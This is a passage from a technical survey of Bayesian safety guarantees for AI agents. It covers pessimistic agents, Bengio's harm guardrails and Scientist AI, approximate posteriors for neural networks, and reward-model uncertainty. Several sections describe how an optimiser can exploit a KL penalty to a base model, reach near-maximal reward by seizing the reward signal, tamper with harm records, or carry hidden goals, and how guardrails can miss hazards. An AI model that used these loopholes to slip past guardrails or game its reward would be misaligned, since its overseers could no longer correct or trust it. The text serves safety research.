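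Chance could still push the true model's weight down, and the twin's with it. A standard result about fair bets limits this risk: the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. Combining the two steps gives, for each event:

P(the agent never causes the event for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

Here w is the twin's prior weight. If w is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%. If w is one in a billion, the same guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred billion.

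The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the agent's world models, and the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor.
- The list contains every world model that a program can run within the chosen limits, which ensures that the twins are on it.
- Rewards in the real world never fall below some fixed amount above zero, so the twin's prediction of zero is always worse than reality.
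- The agent calculates its posterior and its best plan exactly.

To conclude that the event never happens at all, designers must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

The proof does not require the event to be bad, so pessimism also prevents useful events that have never happened before. Suppose the pump's pipes are sound, but the agent gives 0.1% of its weight to a twin in which the first use of high pressure ends all reward. At β = 99.95% the twin is in the set, and the agent never raises the pressure on its own, however many years of readings it collects at normal pressure. It might do so only if the mentor first raises the pressure and the rewards continue, which refutes the twin.

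### Why a penalty towards an imitator can fail

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback is another way to keep an agent close to behaviour that people trust. However, it measures the distance to a base model, which only imitates the people who produced its training data. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates.

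Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and an imitator that has seen limited data gives the button a 1% chance. The imitator is a good copy, since the divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats (units of the natural logarithm). An agent that always presses the button has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, which a moderate budget allows, but an infinite divergence from the person.

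Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator that favours simple hypotheses, halving a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. The argument again uses twins, but this time they work against safety. Every hypothesis about the person has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The twin's program needs extra code only to describe the event, the reward function, a reward target and a search for such a plan. If this code takes 100 bits, the twin keeps at least 2^−100 of the original's weight, however much data the imitator has on the person. An agent that waits for the event and then adopts the plan diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, over the rest of its life. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per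 action.

More training data barely helps. As the history gets longer, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a modest budget. This is a safety problem only if getting nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

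Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral's base model played the student, and the agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to switch to a simple policy of saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning the agent 0.5. With 10 nats, it made this switch less reliably.

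A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the base model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

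Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, even though the same limit on total divergence then allowed less per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, which suggests that designers should limit the total divergence as well as the average per token. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behaviour with little divergence. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator and the simplicity of silence did not come from earning a high reward.

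### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed earlier. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person, chosen by a slightly different rule from the 2020 agent's. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it.

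If three hypotheses put the chance of pressing the button at 0, 1% and 5%, the imitator uses the lowest and never presses it. The same hypotheses put the chance of leaving the button alone at 100%, 99% and 95%, so the imitator leaves it alone with probability 95%. With the remaining 5% probability, it asks the person what to do.

If the set contains the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any agent is then at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so keeping an agent within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the person. The true description stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times that description's prior weight.

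The probability of asking shrinks over time, but an agent may still have to refuse to act because no policy fits its budget. Cohen and colleagues also expect the method to limit how far an agent can surpass people. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues mention a group of separately trained models as a possible stand-in for the set, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

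### A bound on the chance of harm

We can use the same reasoning to check one action at a time. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if the chance of harm is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The most worried member's estimate of harm is never below the correct one, whereas a majority vote may be wrong. In practice some theories are much more plausible than others, so the guardrail has to ignore those with very little support.

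They prove one bound for independent data, meaning that every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ P(harm | action, cautious theory)

The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted chance of harm. The bound holds once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate on the truth, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

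An agent's own actions affect what it observes next, so its data are usually not independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues use the same α rule as the pessimistic imitator:

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) in the set

This holds simultaneously for all times and actions with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. Both bounds require a countable list of theories in which the true one has positive prior weight.

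In the pump example, suppose the pipe is cracked and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. The chance of harm from high pressure, averaged over the posterior, is 4.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow it. The cautious guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. The products are 0.007 for sound pipes, 0.010 for worn pipes and 0.030 for cracked pipes, so it uses the cracked-pipe theory, under which the chance of harm is 60%, and blocks the action.

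With the α rule, the cracked pipe is in the set if α is at most 5%. At α = 10% it drops out and the estimate falls to 4%, far below the real risk. If the weights in the table are the agent's starting weights, a guarantee with 95% probability requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. To choose α, the designers would need to know roughly how much weight the true theory has, without knowing which theory is true.

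Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. One of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the average rewards, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit. The agent started with equal weights on all the patterns and played games of up to 25 pulls. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average.

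For large α, the estimate was too low in most cases where an arm's true chance of an explosion was 50%. Across all arms, the bound still held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, because the estimates for safer arms were usually high enough. A good overall success rate can hide failures on the actions that matter most. Guaranteeing the bound with 95% probability would have required α below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is so strict that the agent can do very little. The test was favourable, since the true hypothesis was on the agent's list and the agent computed its posterior exactly.

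Practical guardrails face a similar trade-off. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that blocking language-model agents based on a world model's predictions sometimes protected them, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and blocking could reduce the number of tasks completed.

The set also helps when the records of harm are unreliable. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The data can't distinguish the two while the records are accurate, so both stay in the set if it is large enough. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

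### When the true model is missing

Now suppose the pipe is cracked but the agent has no model of a cracked pipe. The other two models share all the weight, 74% for sound pipes and 26% for worn ones. The estimated chance of a burst is at most 4% for every α, and the value of high pressure is at least 0.864 for every β. The guardrail therefore allows high pressure, and the agent, however pessimistic it is, chooses it, although the real chance of a burst is still 60%.

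Data collected at normal pressure makes the agent more confident without correcting it. Suppose the models for sound, worn and cracked pipes put the chance of a brief pressure drop on an ordinary day at 10%, 20% and 30%, and the agent sees 30 drops in 100 days. If the agent's list includes the cracked-pipe model, that model's weight rises from 5% to 77%. If not, the odds of worn pipes over sound ones reach about 100,000 to one, and the agent becomes almost certain that the risk is 4%. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data the posterior settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth in KL divergence. A theory that is closest on pressure readings can still be wrong about bursts.

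A designer could notice the problem by checking the fit, since worn pipes would produce 30 or more drops only about 1% of the time. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the harm bound requires someone to establish that the truth is on the list, which may be as hard as the original safety problem. This unsigned draft was automatically rejected by the forum LessWrong under its rule against text written by language models, so it carries no authority beyond its argument. The draft points out that the bound provides no weaker guarantee when the list is only approximately right. It also argues that verifying that the truth is on the list means checking whether the system's world model is adequate for predicting harm, a check that a working guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

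This objection is strong for a short list like the pump's, but weaker for a very long one. Cohen and Hutter note that an agent could consider essentially every world model that a program can compute, which makes the assumption nearly harmless but the posterior intractable. Nobody then needs to check the list, but the true model's prior weight becomes tiny. If each bit of program length halves the prior weight and the true model takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10^−301. A 99% guarantee then needs α below 10^−303, and a threshold that low admits an enormous number of models, including many in which ordinary actions cause disasters.

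A long period in which the mentor makes all the choices would give the true hypothesis more weight before the agent takes over, but it would not rule out hypotheses that differ from the true one only about things nobody has tried. Broadening the list of hypotheses therefore replaces the risk of missing a danger with the risk of an agent that does almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also have no method yet for correcting errors in a learned estimate of the posterior, or for preventing an agent from finding actions that exploit those errors.

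### Scientist AI

Bengio's longer-term plan is to train a neural network to estimate the posterior and use it as the guardrail. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that a system should keep every explanation the data allow, because even unlimited observations can fit several accounts of what causes what. Standard training can settle on just one. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, called Scientist AI. Scientist AI was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

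*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case for the Predictor, the core component of its design, which takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. The Predictor is meant to learn from human writing without picking up human goals, so its training data present measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim by a named source. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain group said so, and the Predictor has to infer whether it is true.

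Training uses only a fixed dataset and a prior. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so the Predictor has no direct incentive to manipulate anyone. Separate code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. This guardrail uses the Predictor's averaged probability, whereas the 2024 bound uses the plausible theory that gives harm the highest probability. For the original three pump models, the average is 4.7% and the highest is 60%.

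The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of a specified harm even behind the guardrail:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands with similar training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. Training can multiply the share in any band by at most C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

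The inequality itself needs only the existence of C, plus the condition that training can't reach Predictors that were impossible at the start. The wider case for accuracy and safety also requires the following:

- The list of world models includes a correct one, and the data are informative and not chosen to manipulate the result.
- The training objective reaches its minimum only at the exact posterior.
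- No part of training rewards, ranks or selects Predictors by the consequences of their answers.
- The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, since many small acceptable risks can add up.

The assumption that the truth is on the list matters here because the theorem measures danger by the exact posterior's estimate of harm, not by the real frequency of harm. If the posterior misses a hazard, as the pump's did without the cracked pipe, a Predictor can count as safe under the theorem when it isn't. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data are enough for the posterior to capture the relevant hazards.

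They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the system is safe in the limit. This result does not cover the intermediate Predictors produced during training.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, sending each one 100 safety-critical replies. If 1% of Predictors would wrongly approve any one reply and the errors were independent, the share that approved all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, but this estimate does, and a neural network's errors may well be related. One systematic blind spot, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could produce thousands of these errors at once. Bengio and colleagues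 acknowledge that their estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

The safety case covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues have not yet written an algorithm for separating facts from claims. The accuracy results hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

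In practice, neither C nor R can be computed directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

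## How neural networks stand in for a posterior

The proofs about deferring and pessimistic agents start from an already computed posterior. For a neural network, every practical method replaces the posterior over the weights with something easier to compute.

### Why nobody can compute the exact posterior

Ordinary training already does part of the work. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, the usual training loss contains the posterior up to a constant:

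P(w | data) = exp(−L(w)) / Z

Here w is one setting of all the weights, and L(w) is its total loss on the data plus a penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior. Comparing two settings is easy, since a setting whose total loss is 2 lower than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Computing Z, the sum of exp(−L(w)) over every setting, is hard. Even if each weight in a network with 2.7 million weights could take only two values, the number of terms in this sum would have more than 800,000 digits. Predictions need a second sum of the same size, which averages the outputs of all the settings in proportion to their probability.

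Standard training searches for the single setting of the weights with the lowest loss. Substitutes for a posterior either collect a few plausible settings or fit a simple distribution around one.

### Sampling from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable weights lie lower. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. The rule needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so Z cancels out. After enough rounds, the accepted points are samples from the true posterior.

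Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's specialised chips, and one sample could still take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They recommend a path length of π/2 times the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/40 and a step size of 0.00001, that means about 25,000 steps, each using all the data. Longer steps need less computation but are less accurate. When they raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 on an image classifier, the average acceptance rate fell from 72% to 12.5%. They use HMC as a reference for judging less demanding methods and don't propose it for practical use. The reference is also imperfect, because for some weights their separate runs were clearly sampling from different regions.

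Stochastic-gradient methods estimate the slope from a small batch of data at each step. The simplest is Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built by adding noise to ordinary training:

w ← w + ε · g + √(2ε/N) · noise

ε is the step size, N is the number of training examples, g is a batch's estimate of the gradient of the log posterior divided by N, and the noise is a standard normal draw for each weight. Without the noise term, this is ordinary gradient training, which settles at a minimum of the loss. The noise keeps the weights moving around that minimum, so saved copies of them can serve as posterior samples.

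Small batches add unwanted noise, but its variance shrinks with ε², while the variance of the deliberate noise shrinks with ε. Gradually reducing ε therefore makes the method exact in the limit. In practice, people often keep ε constant and accept a permanent bias, according to *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024). The method also skips HMC's accept-or-reject rule. Each step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, but successive samples are similar, so the run has to be longer, and every sample kept is a full copy of the network.

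### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble avoids these long runs by training several networks separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell start five networks from different random weights and train each on all the data in a different random order. They advise against the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and the networks trained that way did worse.

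When the output is a number, each network predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's mean μ* is the average of the means, and its variance is:

σ*² = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

Suppose five networks predict means of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for the same answer, each with a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from the noise each network predicts and 0.08 from the disagreement between their means. Users treat the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

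Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the compute and memory of one, although the work can proceed in parallel. The ensemble replaces the posterior with five equally weighted points, which can lie in different valleys of the loss but don't represent the spread within any of them. Duffield and colleagues show that the standard recipe is a special case of parallel Langevin-type sampling with the noise switched off, and that restoring the noise makes the ensemble converge to the posterior. They add that ordinary ensembles are already nearly right when there is a lot of data, because the missing noise is then tiny. But the posterior within a valley is also narrow in that case, and its width would come from the missing noise.

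Equal weights can help when every hypothesis is wrong. The writing assistant whose user picked the short draft 60% of the time had only two hypotheses, 80% and 40%, and Bayes' rule made it almost certain of one of them. An equal mixture of the two predicts exactly 60%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make the general point that Bayesian averaging gradually selects one hypothesis, whereas an ensemble combines several.

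### Random priors

An ensemble's disagreement comes from accidents of training, and nothing ensures that its members disagree where data are missing. If an agent has never received a reward, every member may simply learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by giving each member a second network with random weights that never change. The steps for each member are:

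1. Perturb the training data, by adding noise or by resampling.
2. Draw a random prior network.
3. Train the main network so that the sum of the two networks' outputs fits the perturbed data.
4. Use that sum as the member's prediction.

Where there are data, training cancels out the differences between the prior networks. Elsewhere, they remain and the members disagree.

For a model that is linear in its weights, with normally distributed noise and prior, this procedure yields exact posterior samples. Suppose a single weight has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and we have one measurement of 2 with noise variance 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 1/2. Each ensemble member draws a noisy measurement around 2 and a prior value around 0, and its best fit is halfway between them. Across members, this midpoint has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + 1)/4, or 1/2, matching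 the posterior. Dropping either source of randomness reduces the variance to 1/4, and dropping both makes every member give exactly 1, leaving no variance across the ensemble.

The guarantee no longer holds for deep networks, and how much the members disagree away from the data depends on the size and design of the prior networks. The priors add little computation during training because their weights stay fixed, but the agent has to run them with every prediction.

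### Fitting a simple distribution

Variational inference replaces samples with a formula for the posterior. In Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight has its own normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both to minimise:

KL(q ‖ prior) − average over q of log P(data | w)

The loss differs from the KL divergence from the fitted distribution q to the true posterior only by a constant that contains the normalising constant Z, so minimising one minimises the other. Each weight has a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Each training step draws a standard normal number for every weight, multiplies it by the standard deviation, adds the mean, runs the network with the resulting weights, and backpropagates the gradients to both parameters. To make a prediction, the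 user draws several sets of weights and averages the outputs.

q is approximate because it covers one valley and treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights have prior variance 1, and the data fix their sum precisely (with an error variance of 0.01) but give no information about their difference. In the exact posterior, the difference still has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best fit with independent weights gives it a standard deviation of 0.14, because a wide spread in either weight alone would contradict the known sum. For an input whose output depends on the difference, the predicted standard deviation is therefore ten times too small.

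Monte Carlo dropout needs no new parameters. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network T times, and calculate:

variance ≈ 1/τ + variance of the T outputs

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proves that dropout training approximately minimises the KL divergence to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model of functions. The constant τ represents noise in the data and is calculated from the dropout rate, the weight penalty and the number of examples. Training takes no extra computation, and the T runs can be done in parallel.

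The weakness of this approach is that the designer normally fixes the dropout rate in advance. Osband and colleagues proved that if the weight penalty stays fixed, repeating the dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. In the single-weight example, the exact variance is 1/2 after one measurement of 2 and 1/1,001 after 1,000 independent measurements of 2, but the dropout distribution is the same in both cases. Later versions learn the rate from the data, which improves the approximation but does not bound its error.

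### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the final weights and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature:

P(w | data) ≈ Normal(w_trained, H⁻¹)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, and wide in directions where the loss is flat. Building the distribution takes about one more pass through the data, but H has an entry for every pair of weights. A network with 2.7 million weights needs about 7.3 trillion entries, or 29 terabytes at four bytes each.

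Engineers therefore simplify H. The version that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal, which in the example with two weights makes the same tenfold error as variational inference. Kronecker factoring is better because it keeps the links between weights in the same layer, representing them by two much smaller matrices. The last-layer version treats only the final layer as uncertain. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes this as a normal distribution over that layer's weights, with all the others fixed at their trained values.

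To get the uncertainty of an output, Daxberger and colleagues recommend treating the network as linear near its trained weights:

variance of f(x) ≈ J(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ J(x)

J(x) lists how much the output changes with each weight. In the last-layer version, for a network with one output, J(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers pass to the final layer, and the formula holds without the linear assumption.

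All the versions describe the posterior around a single valley of the loss and assume it is Gaussian there. The last-layer version also assumes the features are right. If the earlier layers give two inputs the same features, both get the same uncertainty, even if the network has seen thousands of examples like the first and none like the second.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a random index z along with its input x. The user draws z from a fixed distribution, and the output's variation with z expresses epistemic uncertainty. To predict several outcomes together, the network holds z fixed, multiplies the probabilities of the separate outcomes, and then averages over z:

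P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) · P(y₂ | x₂, z)

This solves the problem of the two coins, which have the same forecast for a single flip but different joint probabilities. For the fair coin, the network outputs 50% heads whatever z is. For the coin that always lands the same way, it can output heads when z is positive and tails when z is negative. Averaging over z then gives the correct joint probabilities for both.

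The definition covers the other methods too. An ensemble of K networks is an epistemic neural network in which z is a whole number from 1 to K that picks the member. Osband and colleagues introduced the format to allow designs that have no distribution over weights at all. Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a conventional one:

f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(x, z)

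The epinet takes its features φ(x) from inside the base network, usually from the last hidden layer. Its index z is a list of standard normal numbers (30 for an image classifier). The learned part starts near zero, and the prior part is random and fixed, as in the 2018 ensembles. Each training step draws several values of z and minimises the ordinary loss for each. Training therefore cancels the prior part's variation with z where there are data and leaves it elsewhere. Gradients from the epinet do not flow back into the base network, which made training more reliable and lets engineers attach an epinet to a finished model.

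For each prediction, the base network runs once, and only the epinet runs again for each value of z. The image classifier with its epinet had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) attached an epinet to the language model BERT. They measured uncertainty both by the variance of the predicted probabilities across z and by the entropy formula that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, with z in place of the hypotheses.

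The epinet doesn't update by Bayes' rule, but Osband and colleagues proved that for linear models with Gaussian noise, its predictions approach exact Bayesian ones as the index gets longer. For deep networks, its uncertainty estimates depend on the design of the random prior and on how the learned part generalises.

### Attaching uncertainty to a reward model

Reward models usually start from a large pretrained language model, so training several from scratch is rarely practical. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that need less compute, each of which turns a prompt and an answer into a reward r and an uncertainty u. The bounds on the reward are r ± β · u, where β is a scaling factor the designer chooses. In the table, K is the number of ensemble members or dropout masks.

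| Construction | What engineers train | Work to score one answer | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several small heads | K small networks that read the features of a frozen language model | One run of the language model and K cheap ones | A few equally weighted heads, with the features taken as correct |
| Ensemble of adapters | K low-rank adapters, each with a linear head | K runs of the language model | A few equally weighted members, with limited changes to the weights |
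| Dropout before the last layer | One fine-tuned language model | One run each of the tuned and original models, then K repeats of the last layer | The dropout rate largely sets the spread |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on frozen features | One run and a matrix product | A normal distribution, with the features taken as correct |

For the first two, r is the average of the members' rewards and u is their standard deviation. During training, a penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. This preserves disagreement between the heads, much as the random prior values did in the single-weight example.

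A low-rank adapter is a small correction to a weight matrix, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Adapters can change how the language model processes the text, which small heads on a frozen model cannot. But each adapter requires a separate run of the model. *RewardUQ* used models with up to 32 billion weights, but only up to 4 billion for adapters and dropout because of the compute they require.

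The dropout construction derives rewards from the language model itself, without a separate reward network. Direct preference optimisation fine-tunes the model on comparisons, and an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original. Masking different parts of the last layer gives different rewards for the same answer.

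The Bayesian linear head is a last-layer Laplace approximation. If z is now the feature vector of an answer and θ the head's weights, then:

r = θᵀz and u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = λI + Σ s · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, λ is the strength of the prior, and I is the identity matrix. The weight s is the slope of the logistic function at the difference between the two rewards. It falls from 0.25 when the rewards are equal to 0.045 when they differ by 3, because an easily predicted result carries little information.

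Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the answers in all 100 comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. If every comparison was a close call, the uncertainty of an answer with features (1, 0) is 1/√26, or about 0.20. If every comparison had a lead of 3, it is about 0.43. An answer with features (0, 1) keeps its prior uncertainty of 1 in both cases. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting s to 1, so that engineers can add new comparisons without recalculating the whole sum. The first answer's uncertainty is then about 0.10 in both cases. Raising β can't fix this, because the right correction differs between features.

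### Why rewards must be centred

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, so each member of an ensemble can end up with a different one. Suppose one member gives answers A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both predict that people prefer A 73% of the time, yet the standard deviation between members is 3.5 for each answer's reward. If the bounds on each reward are β standard deviations from its mean, with β = 1, the plausible lead of A over B ranges from −6.1 to 8.1. The bounds on the preference for A then run from 0.2% to 99.97%, although the members agree exactly on that preference.

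The offsets also hide real disagreement. Suppose the members' real disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.1 on one answer and 1 on another, and is unrelated to the offsets. With offsets this large, the measured standard deviations are about 3.54 and 3.67, so a pessimistic agent that subtracts the uncertainty from the reward would penalise the two answers almost equally.

The remedy is to add a term to each member's training loss:

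(γ/n) · Σ (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here n is the number of comparisons and γ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls the midpoint of each compared pair towards zero. In the example, both members would move towards rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and their false disagreement would vanish. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that people often overlook. Because the penalty applies to each pair, it also removes offsets that vary between prompts, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal either.

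A Bayesian linear head has a related problem. H is built only from differences between answers' features, so comparisons never reduce the prior uncertainty about a component that all answers share. The designer can avoid this by calculating the uncertainty of the difference in reward between two answers, using zA − zB in place of z.

Centring makes the members' rewards comparable, but it sets zero by convention at roughly the midpoint of the answers that people compared. An agent in the off-switch game needs zero to be the value of doing nothing, so the members of a centred ensemble can agree closely on every reward and still not indicate whether the agent should act.

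## Proofs about what data and ensemble disagreement cannot reveal

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, but a designer who knows this can include doing nothing as an option. Other gaps are harder to close because some remain however much data an agent collects, and some never show up as disagreement between ensemble members.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

To infer what people want from what they do, an agent must assume something about how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. An agent that watches people learns only their policy π, and has to find a planner and a reward with p(R) = π.

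Every reward fits every policy π under some planner, and the proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. That planner is unrealistic, but realistic planners raise the same problem. Suppose a writing assistant's user picks the short draft over the long one in 73% of comparisons. If the user chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule based on reward alone, the short draft's reward is higher by 1. But perhaps the long draft's reward is higher by 1, and the user skims and gives the short draft a bonus of 2 because it is easier to check. The short draft's net advantage is then −1 + 2 = 1, so the user still picks it 73% of the time.

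If the assistant starts with equal odds on these two explanations, the odds are still equal after a million comparisons, because both explanations give every choice the same probability. If the assistant doesn't consider skimming, the same data make it confident in the wrong answer. Suppose its only hypotheses are that the short draft is better by 1 or worse by 1, with no bias in either case. Each choice of the short draft then multiplies the odds for brevity by e, and each choice of the long one divides them by e. After 100 comparisons in which the short draft is chosen 73 times, the odds are e^46, or about 10^20 to one, that the short draft is better, which is wrong.

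Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Some of the shortest descriptions turn out to be useless:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
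- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Some explanations of a person's behaviour that aren't sensible need only a little more code than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and chooses the actions that least achieve what they want. These results are only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

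Whatever the agent does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its regret (the reward lost compared with the best behaviour) at least half the largest regret possible. Watching people in more situations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add normative assumptions that observed behaviour can't supply, such as "users skim". They see some hope, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and so must already share some of these assumptions.

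### What stays open when the choice rule is right

Even if designers knew exactly how people choose, unlimited data would still leave parts of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which parts in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. The added terms largely cancel along a route, so the best plan stays the same.

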